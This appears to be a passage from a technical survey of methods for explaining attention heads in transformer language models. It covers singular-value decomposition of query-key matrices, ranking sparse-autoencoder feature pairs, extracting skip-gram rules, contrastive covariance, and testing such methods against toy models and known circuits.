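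Weights alone can still be informative. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) used SVD to split an S-inhibition head's output-value matrix into 64 components, and measured how strongly each one connects to the query-key matrix of name-mover head 9.9. The measure is the size of the product of the two matrices, divided by the product of their sizes. It was mostly noise for whole heads, but one of the 64 components in head 8.6 scored 5 standard deviations above the average. Deleting the best-connected component of one S-inhibition head generally reduced head 9.9's preference for the indirect object over the subject by 7% to 14%, but had little effect for head 7.3. Merullo and colleagues didn't need any text to find these components, but they knew which heads to examine from Wang and colleagues' experiments on the running model.

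Singular values can be a poor guide to importance, for a reason that Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, make precise. If every key token has the same component along a right singular vector, softmax cancels the pair's contribution however large its singular value is. They therefore rank each pair by

importance = σₖ × √(variance along ℓₖ × variance along rₖ)

where the variances are across the tokens in a sample of data. A pair with a singular value of 10 and no variation between keys has an importance of 0. A pair with a singular value of 1 and a variance of 4 on each side has an importance of 4.

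Using this ranking, Sanyal and colleagues looked for layers where heads use only a small part of their rank. Removing the low-ranked pairs from those layers lowered F1, a measure of answer accuracy from 0 to 100, by at most 1.75 points. Truncating the same number of other layers in the same model lowered it by up to 50 points. Which layers could be truncated with little loss depended on the task. For example, they were the early to middle layers for sentiment classification and text generation, and the late layers for finding answers in a passage.

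The query-side variance is harder to justify. Suppose every query has a component of 3 along ℓₖ, while some keys have a component of 2 along rₖ and others have 0. The pair adds 6σₖ to the scores of some keys and nothing to the others, so it affects the attention pattern for every query. But its importance is zero because the queries don't vary. Ranking pairs this way could therefore discard a fixed preference for certain keys, like the one a query bias creates.

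Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, adapted the list to a task instead of a single score. They trained a mask over the singular directions of all the attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small to keep the model's predictions similar while using as few directions as possible. On the indirect object task, they kept about 9% of the directions, and accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.70. The effect can be larger than the "minimal impact" described in the paper's summary. On a task that involves predicting a larger number, with about 5% of the directions kept, the exact-match rate was only 0.33.

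In their analysis of head 9.6, the seventh singular direction had two meaningful sides. Names had an average value of about +3.5 along it, and words for actions, such as "went" and "gave", averaged about −4.4. Another direction responded most strongly to names, often more to the first mention than to later ones. The direction with the largest singular value picked out the first token of the text, the case that Franco and Crovella had excluded. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for treating each singular direction as a separate function of the head.

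*Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Pan, Philip and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to vision transformers, whose tokens are image patches. A pair whose left and right vectors point in similar directions increases attention between similar patches. Pan and colleagues found that the early layers of many such models attend more to similar tokens, and the late layers more to dissimilar ones. Many of the pairs were interpretable, for example as links between parts of an object or between foreground and background.

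In *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers*, Doshi and colleagues (2026) separated each patch's vector into a part that depends on its position and a part that depends on the image's content. Across 5,000 images, most of the interaction between queries and keys involved content. In a model trained on labelled images, a few singular-vector pairs accounted for most of the content interaction. In DINOv2, which was trained without labels, the content interaction was spread over many pairs, including ones with small singular values.

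The DINOv2 result is evidence against describing each head with a short list of pairs, at least in this model. Each score could still depend on only a few pairs, since different patches could use different ones.

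## Building and ranking pairs from an existing dictionary

Singular vectors have no labels, so a researcher has to work out what each one represents, head by head. Many models already have sparse autoencoders whose features have descriptions, and these features can supply the pairs instead. This approach requires no training on the query-key matrix. A researcher calculates the pair weight uᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ for every combination of two feature directions in the dictionary. With a dictionary of 24,576 features, each head in GPT-2 small has 604 million pair weights, too many to inspect, so the choice of ranking determines which ones people look at.

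### Three rankings that disagree

The simplest ranking sorts pairs by weight and needs no text. Another runs the model on one prompt and sorts pairs by their contribution to a particular score. A gradient ranking multiplies each pair weight by a variable m, which starts at 1. It then measures how quickly the head's behaviour changes as m changes, and averages the result over a sample of texts.

Suppose a head has three pairs. One links a query feature for computer code to a key feature for weddings, and the two features never occur in the same text. Another links first names to titles like "Aunt". The last links English text to English text. On one prompt, the query token is a first name and there are two possible keys, "Aunt" and another English word:

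| Pair (query, key) | Pair weight | Contribution on "Aunt" | Contribution on the other word | Gradient of the attention weight on "Aunt" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, wedding | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First name, title | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| English, English | 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0 |

"Aunt" has a score of 4.7 and gets 88% of the attention, entirely because of the name-title pair. Ranking by weight puts the code-wedding pair first, although it never contributes to any score. Ranking by contribution puts the English pair first, although it cancels in the softmax. Only the gradient ranking gets this example right. If c is a pair's contribution on a key and a is the key's attention weight, the gradient is

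∂a/∂m = a × (c − average of the pair's contributions over all keys, weighted by attention)

For the name-title pair, this is 0.88 × (2.0 − 1.76) = 0.21. The subtraction removes whatever a pair adds to every key equally.

Gradients can also mislead when attention is already near its maximum, because they measure the effect of small changes, which barely affect attention at that point. If the name-title pair contributed 10 instead of 2, "Aunt" would get 99.995% of the attention and the gradient would fall to about 0.0005. Yet removing the pair would cut the attention on "Aunt" to 50%.

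Gradients predict the effects of interventions on single features fairly well. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared gradients with linear probes, which are classifiers trained on feature activations, across four combinations of model and autoencoder. When deleting a feature had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the probes. The study didn't rank pairs, and a pair's effect passes through a softmax that can saturate, so gradients may be less accurate for pairs.

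The code-wedding problem also occurs in real models. In the Claude 3.5 Haiku head that attends to whatever the text has marked as relevant, Luger and colleagues found that the query feature for multiple-choice questions never activates together with the key feature for sentiment labels. They also projected the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and found that the features with the closest projections also marked relevant content, even though they were nearly orthogonal to "correct answer" in the residual stream. A multiple-choice query feature should therefore have large weights with many key features it never activates with. These weights explain no attention on ordinary text, but they are the best evidence that the head treats its separate cases as one.

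### What the largest weights look like

An early attempt at a weight ranking used layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and a public dictionary of about 16,000 features. The resulting tables are hard to interpret. In head 0, one query feature for numerical patterns in lists appears in 14 of the 31 largest entries, paired with features for halls of fame, surfaces, percentages and punctuation. This probably reflects the size of that feature's projection into the head more than any relation between lists and halls of fame. The layer's normalisation weights may enlarge the projections of some features.

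Head 7 has a clearer pattern. A feature for conditional phrases has a weight of 0.33 with itself, and a feature for performance metrics has a weight of 0.32 with itself. The two weights between these features are about −0.33 and −0.32. We'd expect four weights of nearly equal size with these signs if the two features pointed in opposite directions within the space the head reads. In that case, the ranking uses four entries for one direction, which a singular-vector decomposition could represent with one pair. We also have no reason to think that performance metrics are opposite in meaning to conditional phrases.

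Liu and Deng use the weights to classify features instead of listing pairs. As described earlier, they calculate a simulated attention pattern in which all the features in a dictionary compete as keys. Besides query specialists, they look for "key hubs", features that receive on average more than 25% of the simulated attention from the ten query features that attend to them most. Averaged over layers, the results were:

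| Model | Features in dictionary | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 16,384 | 53.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32,768 | 9.8% | 0.9% |

Liu and Deng suggest that Llama's larger dictionary may split one concept into several features, each with a fraction of the original weight. This could produce the gap even if attention in Llama is no less specialised. For example, a query feature with a weight of 14 on one key feature and 0 on the other 16,383 gives that key feature 98.7% of the simulated attention. If the query feature splits into two equal halves, each has a weight of 7 and gives the key feature only 6.3%. On a real token, both halves would be active and their contributions would add up to 14, so the head would behave as before.

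To check their classification, Liu and Deng removed features on real text. Removing a query specialist changed the head's attention pattern much more than removing a comparison feature, with median ratios of 43 to 2,161 depending on the layer and model. For key hubs the ratios were 9 to 37, although the absolute changes in average attention were at most about 0.003. These ratios are probably too high, because removing a weakly active feature has little effect, whatever its weights. Each comparison feature was active on the same token and had a direction of nearly the same length, but Liu and Deng chose the text where the specialist was most active and didn't match how strongly the two features were active.

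The test also concerns features, so it can't confirm any particular pair. The formula for the weights omits rotary position encoding, which both models use, so strictly speaking the weights apply only at a distance of zero, where a token attends to itself.

Even so, the weights reflect a real feature of the models' architecture. The number of specialists in Gemma-2 rises and falls with a period of two layers, which matches its alternation between local and full attention. The pattern is absent from the features of Llama-3.1, which doesn't alternate in this way.

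In most Gemma-2 layers, features that promote a coherent group of output tokens tend to have smaller query-key scores than other features. Ranking by weight may therefore favour the features that are hardest to label. In Llama's early layers, however, features that recognise particular input tokens can have larger scores.

### Rules for the output of a head

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton narrow the search to the pairs that matter for a particular output. They trained a separate dictionary of 2,048 features on the output of each head in GPT-2 small. For the inputs, they reused a public residual-stream dictionary of 24,576 features.

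An output feature becomes active when the head attends to tokens that carry the right information. Friedman and colleagues therefore give each key feature a value score, which is how much it would promote the output feature if the head put all its attention on a token where the key feature was active at strength one. For each output feature, they then:

1. take the 100 key features with the highest value scores
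2. take, for each of these, the 100 query features with the highest pair weights
3. rank the resulting 10,000 pairs, either by pair weight times value score or by a gradient

The gradient measures how the output feature's activation changes with m, averaged over a small set of texts. The 10,000 candidates are 0.0017% of the 604 million possible pairs. Each of the head's 2,048 output features has its own list of candidates, but together the lists cover at most 3.4% of the head's pairs.

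The shortlist is built only from weights, and the gradient can only reorder the pairs already on it. Pairs of features that never occur together can fill many of the 10,000 places. The shortlist also assumes that the features that attract a head's attention are the ones that affect its output. Friedman and colleagues give the counterexample of an output feature that is active when the previous token is an adjective. Position features would determine where the head attends, but its output would depend on features for meaning. The shortlist would omit a position feature with a low value score.

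Each pair can be read as a "skip-gram" rule: if the key feature occurs in the text and the query feature occurs at the current token, the output feature should be active. Some rules are easy to understand in the first layer, where input features correspond to single tokens. For example, one output feature is active on "then" after an earlier "If". Its top pair has a weight of 0.132, compared with 0.088 for the same key with "you". Another output feature, for text about cars, requires a longer list of pairs linking "vehicle", "vehicles" and "truck" to words like "sober", "cruise" and "seat".

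To test the rules, Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 output features from every head. They predicted that an output feature would be active whenever at least one of its rules matched. Precision is the share of these predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of actual activations that the rules predict. Both rankings gave fairly good predictions, which improved as the lists got longer. About 100 rules were enough to describe most of the features well. The gradient ranking reached higher recall with fewer pairs, but had lower precision.

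The difference in precision may partly be an artefact, because Friedman and colleagues set precision to 1 when a list makes no positive predictions. A short list ranked by weight is more likely to make none, since its top pairs may never occur together. Ranking by gradient may also have a problem. ReLU makes the gradient zero when an output feature is inactive, so the ranking gets no information from texts where a rule should not fire.

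The test is lenient on precision for both rankings. The positive examples are the texts with the strongest activations and the negative examples are random, so the test rarely includes a near miss, as Friedman and colleagues acknowledge. The test also doesn't check where the head attends. A rule gets credit when both of its features are present and the output feature is active, even if the head was attending to something else.

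Predictions were generally worse in later layers and needed more rules. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the input features may be the cause. They also discuss the possibility that several pairs jointly determine a score. For instance, "If" and "then" might raise the score while another pair lowers it when the two words are far apart. A rule that checks for one pair at a time can't represent their combined effect.

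### Rules about absence and number

A list of the strongest positive pairs also misses features that suppress an output. One output feature in the first layer is active on "com" when "://" came earlier, as in a web address. But "com" has a higher pair weight with "twitter" (0.097) than with "://" (0.079), and "twitter" has a value score of about zero. If the address contains "twitter", it draws attention away from "://" and weakens the output feature. Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule because the output depends on "twitter" being absent.

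To find such distractors, they took each output feature's best pair and checked whether any other key feature had a higher weight with the same query feature but a negative value score. Most output features have a distractor, and distractors are more common in later layers. For the first layer, the paper gives the share of output features with one as over a quarter in one place and over a third in another.

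A distractor found in the weights may not often matter in practice. Between 5% and 25% of texts that matched a skip-gram rule also contained its distractor, and the output feature was less active in those texts. In the first layer, Friedman and colleagues also added the distracting word to the start of a text one to four times, and activation fell further with each copy. However, any added word takes some attention, so comparing the distractor with neutral words would strengthen this evidence.

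Softmax can also make a head sensitive to how often something occurs. Suppose every copy of "games" has a score of 0 and the exponentiated scores of the other tokens sum to 9. One copy gets 1/10 = 10% of the attention, two get 2/11 = 18% and three get 3/12 = 25%. An output feature with a threshold at 15% would become active only at the second copy. Ranking individual pairs would not reveal this rule, because the pair weight and the contribution to each score never change. Friedman and colleagues found a few counting rules like this in GPT-2 small, including a first-layer feature that tends to be more active when "games" occurs several times.

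### Listing contributions on one prompt

Most features in the dictionary are inactive on a single prompt, so there are few enough active feature pairs to calculate every contribution. Kamath and colleagues do this for a chosen head and pair of tokens, then sort the contributions by size.

They first have to choose the head. For this they use a graph of how features in one layer influence features in the next, and calculate how much each head contributes to each connection. If a source feature has activation a_s and direction v_s, and the target feature has activation a_t and direction v_t, a head's share is

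a_s a_t (v_tᵀ W_O W_V v_s) × (the head's attention weight between the two tokens)

where W_O and W_V are the matrices that determine what the head moves. Features in every layer are necessary for this. If a connection skipped several layers, information could take many routes through successive heads, and the number of routes would grow exponentially with the number of layers.

On the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that carry "Sally" forward match "name of an aunt or uncle" in both the query and the key, and they also attend to names in general. To test this, Kamath and colleagues selected the 3% to 10% of heads with the largest shares and removed the aunt-and-uncle features from "Sally", but only where those heads computed their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts instead. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads,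 intervening on fewer than half as many heads produced the same effect. They think other heads compensate when the selected ones stop attending, much as in Wang and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2.

"Aunt Mary Sue" shows why one pair isn't always enough. As described earlier, "Mary" matches "token after Mary", and the aunt-and-uncle features match each other, with only weak cross terms. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the table of contributions has a rank of at least two. Suppose the two matches contribute 3 and 2, with cross terms of zero. If the head were making a single combined match, the table would have rank one, and the cross terms would have to multiply to 3 × 2 = 6, for example about 2.4 each. Merging the two pairs into one would therefore predict attention that doesn't occur.

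Kamath and colleagues ran their most detailed interventions on the banana example. The two sets of heads described earlier compare "banana" directly with the colour in the question, the first attending to "banana" when the colour fits and the second when it doesn't. The researchers had expected the model to work out that bananas are yellow before making the comparison, but they found no clear evidence of this step. When they shifted the queries from "yellow" to "red", the first set attended less to "banana" and the second more, and shifts of moderate strength were enough to change the answer.

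Scaling the output of even one of these heads could change the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the first set of heads took larger interventions than changing "Yes" to "No" through the second. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, so one clear mismatch is enough to reject it, but the heads must agree to accept it.

The same heads also seem to check arithmetic. In a prompt about whether 18 + 5 = 23, a query feature for numbers five apart interacts with a key feature for "5", raising the score in the first set of heads and lowering it in the second. With "6" in place of "5", the signs reverse. This is better evidence for a general role than the banana prompt alone, but the researchers say they need to do more work to find out which properties the heads can check.

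These interventions change a feature and therefore every pair that includes it. They show that "yellow" in the query affects where the heads attend, but not how much of the effect comes from its pair with "banana".

### From individual prompts to a general rule

The contributions on one prompt can suggest a rule that is slightly wrong. One early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku handles years, which the model's tokenizer splits into "1" and a three-digit ending. In 1776, for example, the head attends from "776" to "1". Luger and colleagues found the expected pair on each example they examined: a query feature for the particular ending and a key feature for "1". When they tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only from 1000 to 1986, not through 1999 as we'd expect from the examples. Neither the attention patterns nor the lists of pairs had suggested a cutoff.

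A full list for this head would need 987 pairs, one for each ending, although a person could describe them all in one sentence.

Per-prompt lists are most useful when the reason a head attends from one token to another isn't clear from the tokens alone. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to an unrelated "a". The largest contribution to the attention score came from an "Ivory Coast" query feature paired with a "Zambia" key feature. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written information about Zambia into the vector for "a".

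When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries, the median attention was 0.27. The head apparently attends when the two places don't match. However, the original example was unusually strong, and they say they only partly understand the head.

### Terms with no feature to explain them

A ranking of feature pairs leaves out the bias and error terms unless a researcher lists them too. Ge and colleagues found that a bias term was mainly responsible for a head in GPT-2 small attending to square brackets regardless of the current token.

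Error terms are harder to interpret because they have no features attached. In the question about the end of World War II, Kamath and colleagues could explain why heads attended to the option marked "correct answer". They could trace only a little of how the model had recognised that answer, because the relevant connections from other tokens came largely through reconstruction errors.

Another gap in the method is competition between keys. The method can list the contributions on every key, including negative ones, but Kamath and colleagues have to look for the important inhibitory effects by hand. Subtracting the contributions on a competing key would show what makes up the difference in scores, as relative attention does for the average competitor, but a researcher would still have to choose that competitor in a text with thousands of tokens. Luger and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that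 they had still studied only one query token and one key token at a time. Their analysis wouldn't reveal that a head attends to one kind of token when it is present and to another kind otherwise.

### Fewer attention scores to explain

Another way to simplify the problem is to change the model so that it attends to fewer tokens. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) gave each pair of query and key tokens a gate that is either open or closed. The probability that a gate opens is a logistic function of the dot product of the query and key. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss near its original level.

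GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections between tokens, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. If these percentages count only the connections that a GPT-style model allows, a GPT-2 head keeps about five connections in a 64-token text.

For each connection between features in GPT-2, Draye and colleagues then counted how many combinations of head, query token and key token accounted for 90% of the effect. The sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer combinations and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model accounted for 80% of the effect from "large" to "small", compared with more than 40 in the original. Features for "opposite" and "large" influenced the keys most, which agrees with Kamath and colleagues' analysis of a similar prompt in French. In that analysis,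 weakening the "opposite" query features made Haiku offer synonyms of "small" instead of answering "large".

The gates also change what a decomposition has to explain. Adding the same amount to every key's score doesn't change softmax's output, but a gate depends on the score itself. In these models, a match between an English feature in the query and one in the key would matter, because it could open gates throughout the text. Explaining why a gate is closed, however, doesn't require comparing its key's score with the others.

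None of this reduces the number of feature pairs behind each remaining score. The sparse GPT-2 is also a different model with different attention patterns, so we can't be certain that its pairs explain why the original attends where it does. Sparse post-training makes most sense for someone who intends to use the sparse model.

### What a reused dictionary gains and loses

Reusing a dictionary avoids training a new one, and it also keeps each feature's label the same in every head. The same features can be used to explain both MLPs and attention. This made it possible to trace the "Zambia" feature back to the earlier head that wrote it. Dictionaries trained separately for each layer's queries and keys don't provide such links without further work.

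An ordinary autoencoder is trained to reconstruct whole token vectors, but an attention head uses only a small part of each one. Suppose a token vector has length 10, and a head's score depends only on a component of length 1. If the dictionary reconstructs everything except that component, its squared error is 1 out of a total squared length of 100. A dictionary that captures 99% of the squared length can therefore miss everything that determines the score. Features that no head uses also take up rows and columns in the pair table.

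The masking work on GPT-2 small suggests that a dictionary's training objective matters, since dictionaries trained to reconstruct queries and keys needed far more features than those trained on attention patterns. Residual-stream dictionaries are even further from the attention pattern, so they may do worse. Friedman and colleagues suggest learning the input features jointly with the features of the head's output and favoring short rules, but this would lose some of the convenience of using an existing dictionary.

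Researchers can measure part of the loss on each prompt because the error terms in the full expansion have exact values. If the feature pairs account for only 2 points of a 5-point difference in attention score between two keys, and the error terms supply the other 3, ranking the pairs better won't recover those 3 points.

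## Testing whether the pairs are the ones the head uses

A list of feature pairs can reproduce a head's attention perfectly and still misidentify what the head responds to, because many different lists give the same scores.

Suppose a head matches nouns with nouns and verbs with verbs, each with a pair weight of 1. If the query token has activations x₁ for "noun" and x₂ for "verb", and the key token has y₁ and y₂, then

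score = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂

We can write the same score another way:

score = ½(x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂) + ½(x₁ − x₂)(y₁ − y₂)

The new list pairs "noun or verb" with itself and "noun rather than verb" with itself. Both lists have two pairs and give the same score for every query and key, so we couldn't tell them apart by comparing their scores on any text. Deleting a feature from a token wouldn't help either, because both lists predict the same score for the altered token. We can split any query-key matrix of rank two or more in infinitely many ways like this.

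Each method adds a rule for choosing between the lists. Singular value decomposition requires directions at right angles, but both lists in this example satisfy that rule. A sparse dictionary favours the first list if few tokens are both noun and verb, because then usually only one of its pairs is active at a time. These rules are reasonable assumptions about how models store information, but reproducing the scores accurately doesn't test them. To test them, we need cases where we know the features in advance.

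### Accurate on familiar text

Most real lists are only approximate, so they may also fit only the kind of text that produced them. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets of 20 types. To predict a closing bracket, the second layer's head has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. They simplified this head by keeping only the main directions of its queries and keys, calculated from 1,000 training strings.

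With four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On unfamiliar patterns, the original still predicted almost perfectly, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. An interpretation of those four dimensions would therefore have described a head that generalises worse than the real one.

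A simplified model can also misrepresent the original by performing better than it. When Friedman and colleagues replaced softmax with a rule that puts all attention on the highest-scoring key, the model did slightly better than the original on strings with deeper nesting than it had seen in training. They found similar gaps in models trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages.

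The same risk applies to query-key pairs in ordinary language. Franco and colleagues used ACC++ and found that models reuse the same components for the indirect object task across languages, but often with different signals. A list made from English prompts could therefore have the right heads for French but the wrong pairs.

### Singular vectors and known features

Franco and colleagues checked singular vectors in a toy model where they could see the features. They trained a small network to compress features into fewer dimensions, along with an attention head whose target scores depended on feature pairs they had chosen. In one run, 100 features shared 50 dimensions and the head had to match 20 pairs, with target weights ranging from 26 down to 7. After training, all 40 features in those pairs aligned with singular vectors, and the singular values followed the target weights.

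This setup favours the method, because the features could move to suit the head. The 40 features ended up at right angles to the others. A real token vector has to serve many heads at once and may not have room to keep the features for one head at right angles to the rest.

When features overlap, the ideal singular vector for one feature tilts away from the features that overlap with it. For a head that matches one pair, the researchers prove that each singular vector is proportional to (XXᵀ)⁻¹x, where x is the feature and the columns of X are all the feature directions on that side. If two features are 60 degrees apart in a plane, the singular vector for one is at right angles to the other, and so 30 degrees from the feature it detects.

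They also froze the features and made their directions about as uneven as those of dictionary features in GPT-2. The average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75, which they call good alignment. But a cosine of 0.75 is an angle of about 41 degrees, so I'd be cautious about labelling a feature from a singular vector that far away.

### Contrastive covariance

Nobody has a complete list of the true features of a real model. A researcher can, however, choose one feature and find where a head compares it. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, by Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, does this with a head's queries and keys:

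1. Choose a feature that a query and a key can share, such as a category of object.
2. For each query q, take a matched key k⁺ with the same value of the feature and a mismatched key k⁻ with a different value. The two keys should otherwise be alike.
3. Calculate the average of q k⁺ᵀ over many examples, and call it C⁺. This is a square table that shows how each query coordinate varies with each key coordinate. Do the same with the mismatched keys to get C⁻.
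4. Subtract to get ΔC = C⁺ − C⁻, which removes whatever the two tables have in common.
5. Take the singular value decomposition of ΔC. The recovered rank is the number of singular values needed to capture 99% of the table's squared size. The corresponding left singular vectors span the feature's subspace in the queries, and the right ones span it in the keys.

For example, suppose the first coordinate of every query and key is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second is +1 for round and −1 for square. Each matched key has the query's colour, each mismatched key has the other colour, and both have the same random shape. The colour-colour entry is then 1 in C⁺ and −1 in C⁻, and the other entries average to zero. ΔC therefore has a single nonzero entry, 2, so it has rank one and identifies the first coordinate for both queries and keys. If the keys' shapes tended to match the query's, both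 tables would have the same nonzero shape-shape entry, and the subtraction would remove it.

The diagonal of ΔC adds up to the average difference in score between matched and mismatched keys, before dividing by √d_head. A large off-diagonal entry means only that one query coordinate varies with a different key coordinate. The dot product never multiplies those two coordinates together, so the entry doesn't affect the score. A subspace found in ΔC may therefore not affect attention, so a researcher also has to change the subspace and see whether attention changes.

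Lee and colleagues first did this with single heads trained on a task they call payload retrieval. Each of 16 items had a label and two hidden variables, one a list of r₁ numbers and the other a list of r₂ numbers, all either +1 or −1. A separate selector vector encoded one item's hidden variables in a different way. The head had to attend to that item and output its label.

The method recovered both ranks when r₁ + r₂ was smaller than the head dimension. Swapping the recovered parts of two keys moved all the attention from the correct item to the other one, while swapping random parts of the same size moved much less of it.

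Recovery failed when there were more numbers than the head had dimensions. Lee and colleagues tabulated how strongly each query-side number interacts with each key-side number, which gives pair weights for features they had built themselves. When the numbers fit within the head's dimensions, the table is close to diagonal, meaning each number interacts mostly with its own counterpart. When they don't fit, numbers from one variable also interact with numbers from the other. The rank limit makes this unavoidable, since a head of dimension 8 can't keep 12 matches separate.

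Yet the heads trained on these ±1 variables reached 99% accuracy, even in the crowded settings. This method can therefore misidentify what a head compares even when the head is almost perfectly accurate.

The method finds the right three-dimensional subspace for a variable made of three numbers. But the diagonal tables also show that the head treats the numbers as three independent features, rather than as the single variable the researchers had in mind.

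### Categories, order and word identity

Lee and colleagues then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. Some heads act as filters. Given a list of mixed items and a question about fruit, they attend to the fruits. In three such heads in Llama, the researchers calculated ΔC separately for fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries, and each ΔC had rank one.

The five directions span a five-dimensional subspace. On 1,000 test prompts, the researchers swapped the part of the key in this subspace between an item in the requested category and one in another category. Attention shifted towards the wrong item much more than when they swapped a random five-dimensional part. It didn't shift completely, so these heads must use something else as well.

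The other experiment used prompts that place nine objects in lettered boxes and then ask, for example, which box the jam is in. A head can find the answer by order, because the second object goes with the second box, or by the identity of the word "jam". Lee and colleagues isolated order by shuffling the same nine objects and always asking about the same one. They isolated word identity by replacing "jam" with another word in a copy of each prompt, so the two boxes being compared had the same position.

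The order subspace had a rank of 2 or 3, and the word identity subspace usually had a rank of 9 or 10. Both ranks levelled off as the researchers used more objects. Swapping either subspace between the keys of two boxes moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had a negligible effect. The researchers also ran both sets of swaps on Qwen 3-4B.

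To measure how much of a score the two subspaces explain, the paper splits the query into a part in the order subspace, a part in the word-identity subspace and a remainder. The dot products of these three parts with the key add up to the score. Where the subspaces overlap, the shared part counts as order because the calculation removes the order part first. The paper shows this split for one sentence, in which some of the score remains unexplained, but gives no average over the test prompts.

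In that sentence, word identity contributes more than order. Lee and colleagues point out that this may simply be because its subspace is larger. A random ten-dimensional subspace would contain about 8% of the squared length of one of Llama's 128-dimensional queries, compared with 2% for a three-dimensional subspace.

### When one direction per side isn't enough

The ranks aren't directly comparable because Lee and colleagues tested each category separately, while order and word identity are variables with many possible values. The five categories would also take up several dimensions if they were treated as one variable. The result for order is the most informative because nine positions fit into two or three dimensions. The positions can't each have an independent direction, so the head must compare them as points in a shared space.

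Methods that give each side of a pair one direction describe this badly. Suppose a head stores nine positions as evenly spaced points on a circle, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the query's point and the key's. The correct position scores 1, its two neighbours score 0.77, the next two score 0.17 and the rest are negative. A dictionary with one feature per position would need 81 pair weights, 45 of them positive. A singular value decomposition would need only two pairs, one for the horizontal coordinate and one for the vertical, but neither would mean anything by itself, because the singular values are equal and any other two perpendicular axes would work just as well.

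"Attend to the same position" is a better description than either list. To find it, a method would have to pair a two-dimensional subspace of the queries with one of the keys. The same applies to word identity, where a list of single-direction pairs needs nine or ten pairs, or one for every word. Counting pairs can make one comparison in several dimensions look like many separate rules. Single directions may be adequate for the categories.

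### Choosing the feature first

Contrastive covariance can't replace a search for unknown pairs, because a person has to name the feature before the method can find its subspace. It also depends on well-chosen mismatched keys. In the filter-head experiment, the mismatched keys are items from other categories, so anything else that distinguishes fruits from vehicles could end up in the "fruit" direction. Lee and colleagues suggest unsupervised decomposition as a next step, but that method would have to find each feature's rank as well as its location.

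Prompts written to isolate a feature can also make a head look simpler than it is. The head from the Zambia example seems to attend when two places don't match. To test this, Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, although one of the five is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities.

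The queries and keys supported the same rule. With averages subtracted, a country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities. In the original token vectors, countries and their own cities had a similarity of +0.17, so the head's weights reverse the sign.

In ordinary text, though, many examples didn't clearly fit the rule. Some weren't about places, and others had attention between places in the same region. The rule worked well on sentences designed for it, but it describes only part of what the head does.

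### A dictionary checked against a known circuit

Researchers can also work out a small model's circuit by other means and then check whether a dictionary finds its parts. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, a 2026 workshop paper, did this in response to Wattenberg and Viégas, who warned in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) that methods for finding features might systematically miss how a model combines them. They called this hidden information "dark matter".

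The model has two layers with two attention heads each and no MLPs. It reads five to eight facts of the form "Alice, lives in, Paris" and then a question that gives a relation and a first entity. It learned to answer with the matching second entity every time. *Investigating Relational Composition*, a write-up by one of the researchers, describes the circuit in detail. At the comma after each fact, one first-layer head writes an address for the first entity and the relation, and the other writes the answer. The second-layer heads compare the question with these addresses and attend to the comma that matches.

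The address is almost exactly the sum of a constant vector, a vector for the entity and a vector for the relation, which explains 99.8% of the variation across 1,000 combinations. The right list of pairs for a second-layer head should therefore match entities with entities and relations with relations, instead of listing 1,000 combinations. When the researchers tested the circuit by copying the correct address onto a different fact and corrupting the original, the model gave the other fact's answer.

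They trained SAEs with 1,024 features, eight of them active at a time. The reconstructions were excellent, with 0.3% or less of the variance missing, and the model kept its full accuracy when it used them. To see whether the features matched the circuit, the researchers found the best feature for each value of each variable and calculated its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector:

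| Variable | Where the SAE was trained | Average F1 of best feature |
|---|---|---|
| First entity | Output of the address head | 0.585 |
| Relation | Output of the address head | 0.778 |
| Answer | Residual stream after the first layer | 0.958 |
| Entity and relation together | Residual stream after the first layer | 0.195 |

I think the low score in the last row is mostly what we should expect from an additive address, even though a linear classifier could read the combination of entity and relation from the same residual stream with 100% accuracy. If there are 100 first entities and 10 relations, only one in ten of the inputs that activate a perfect "Alice" feature contains "Alice, lives in". The feature's precision for that combination is 0.1 and its recall is 1, so its F1 score is 0.18. A dictionary that found the true parts would therefore score about this low on the combinations.

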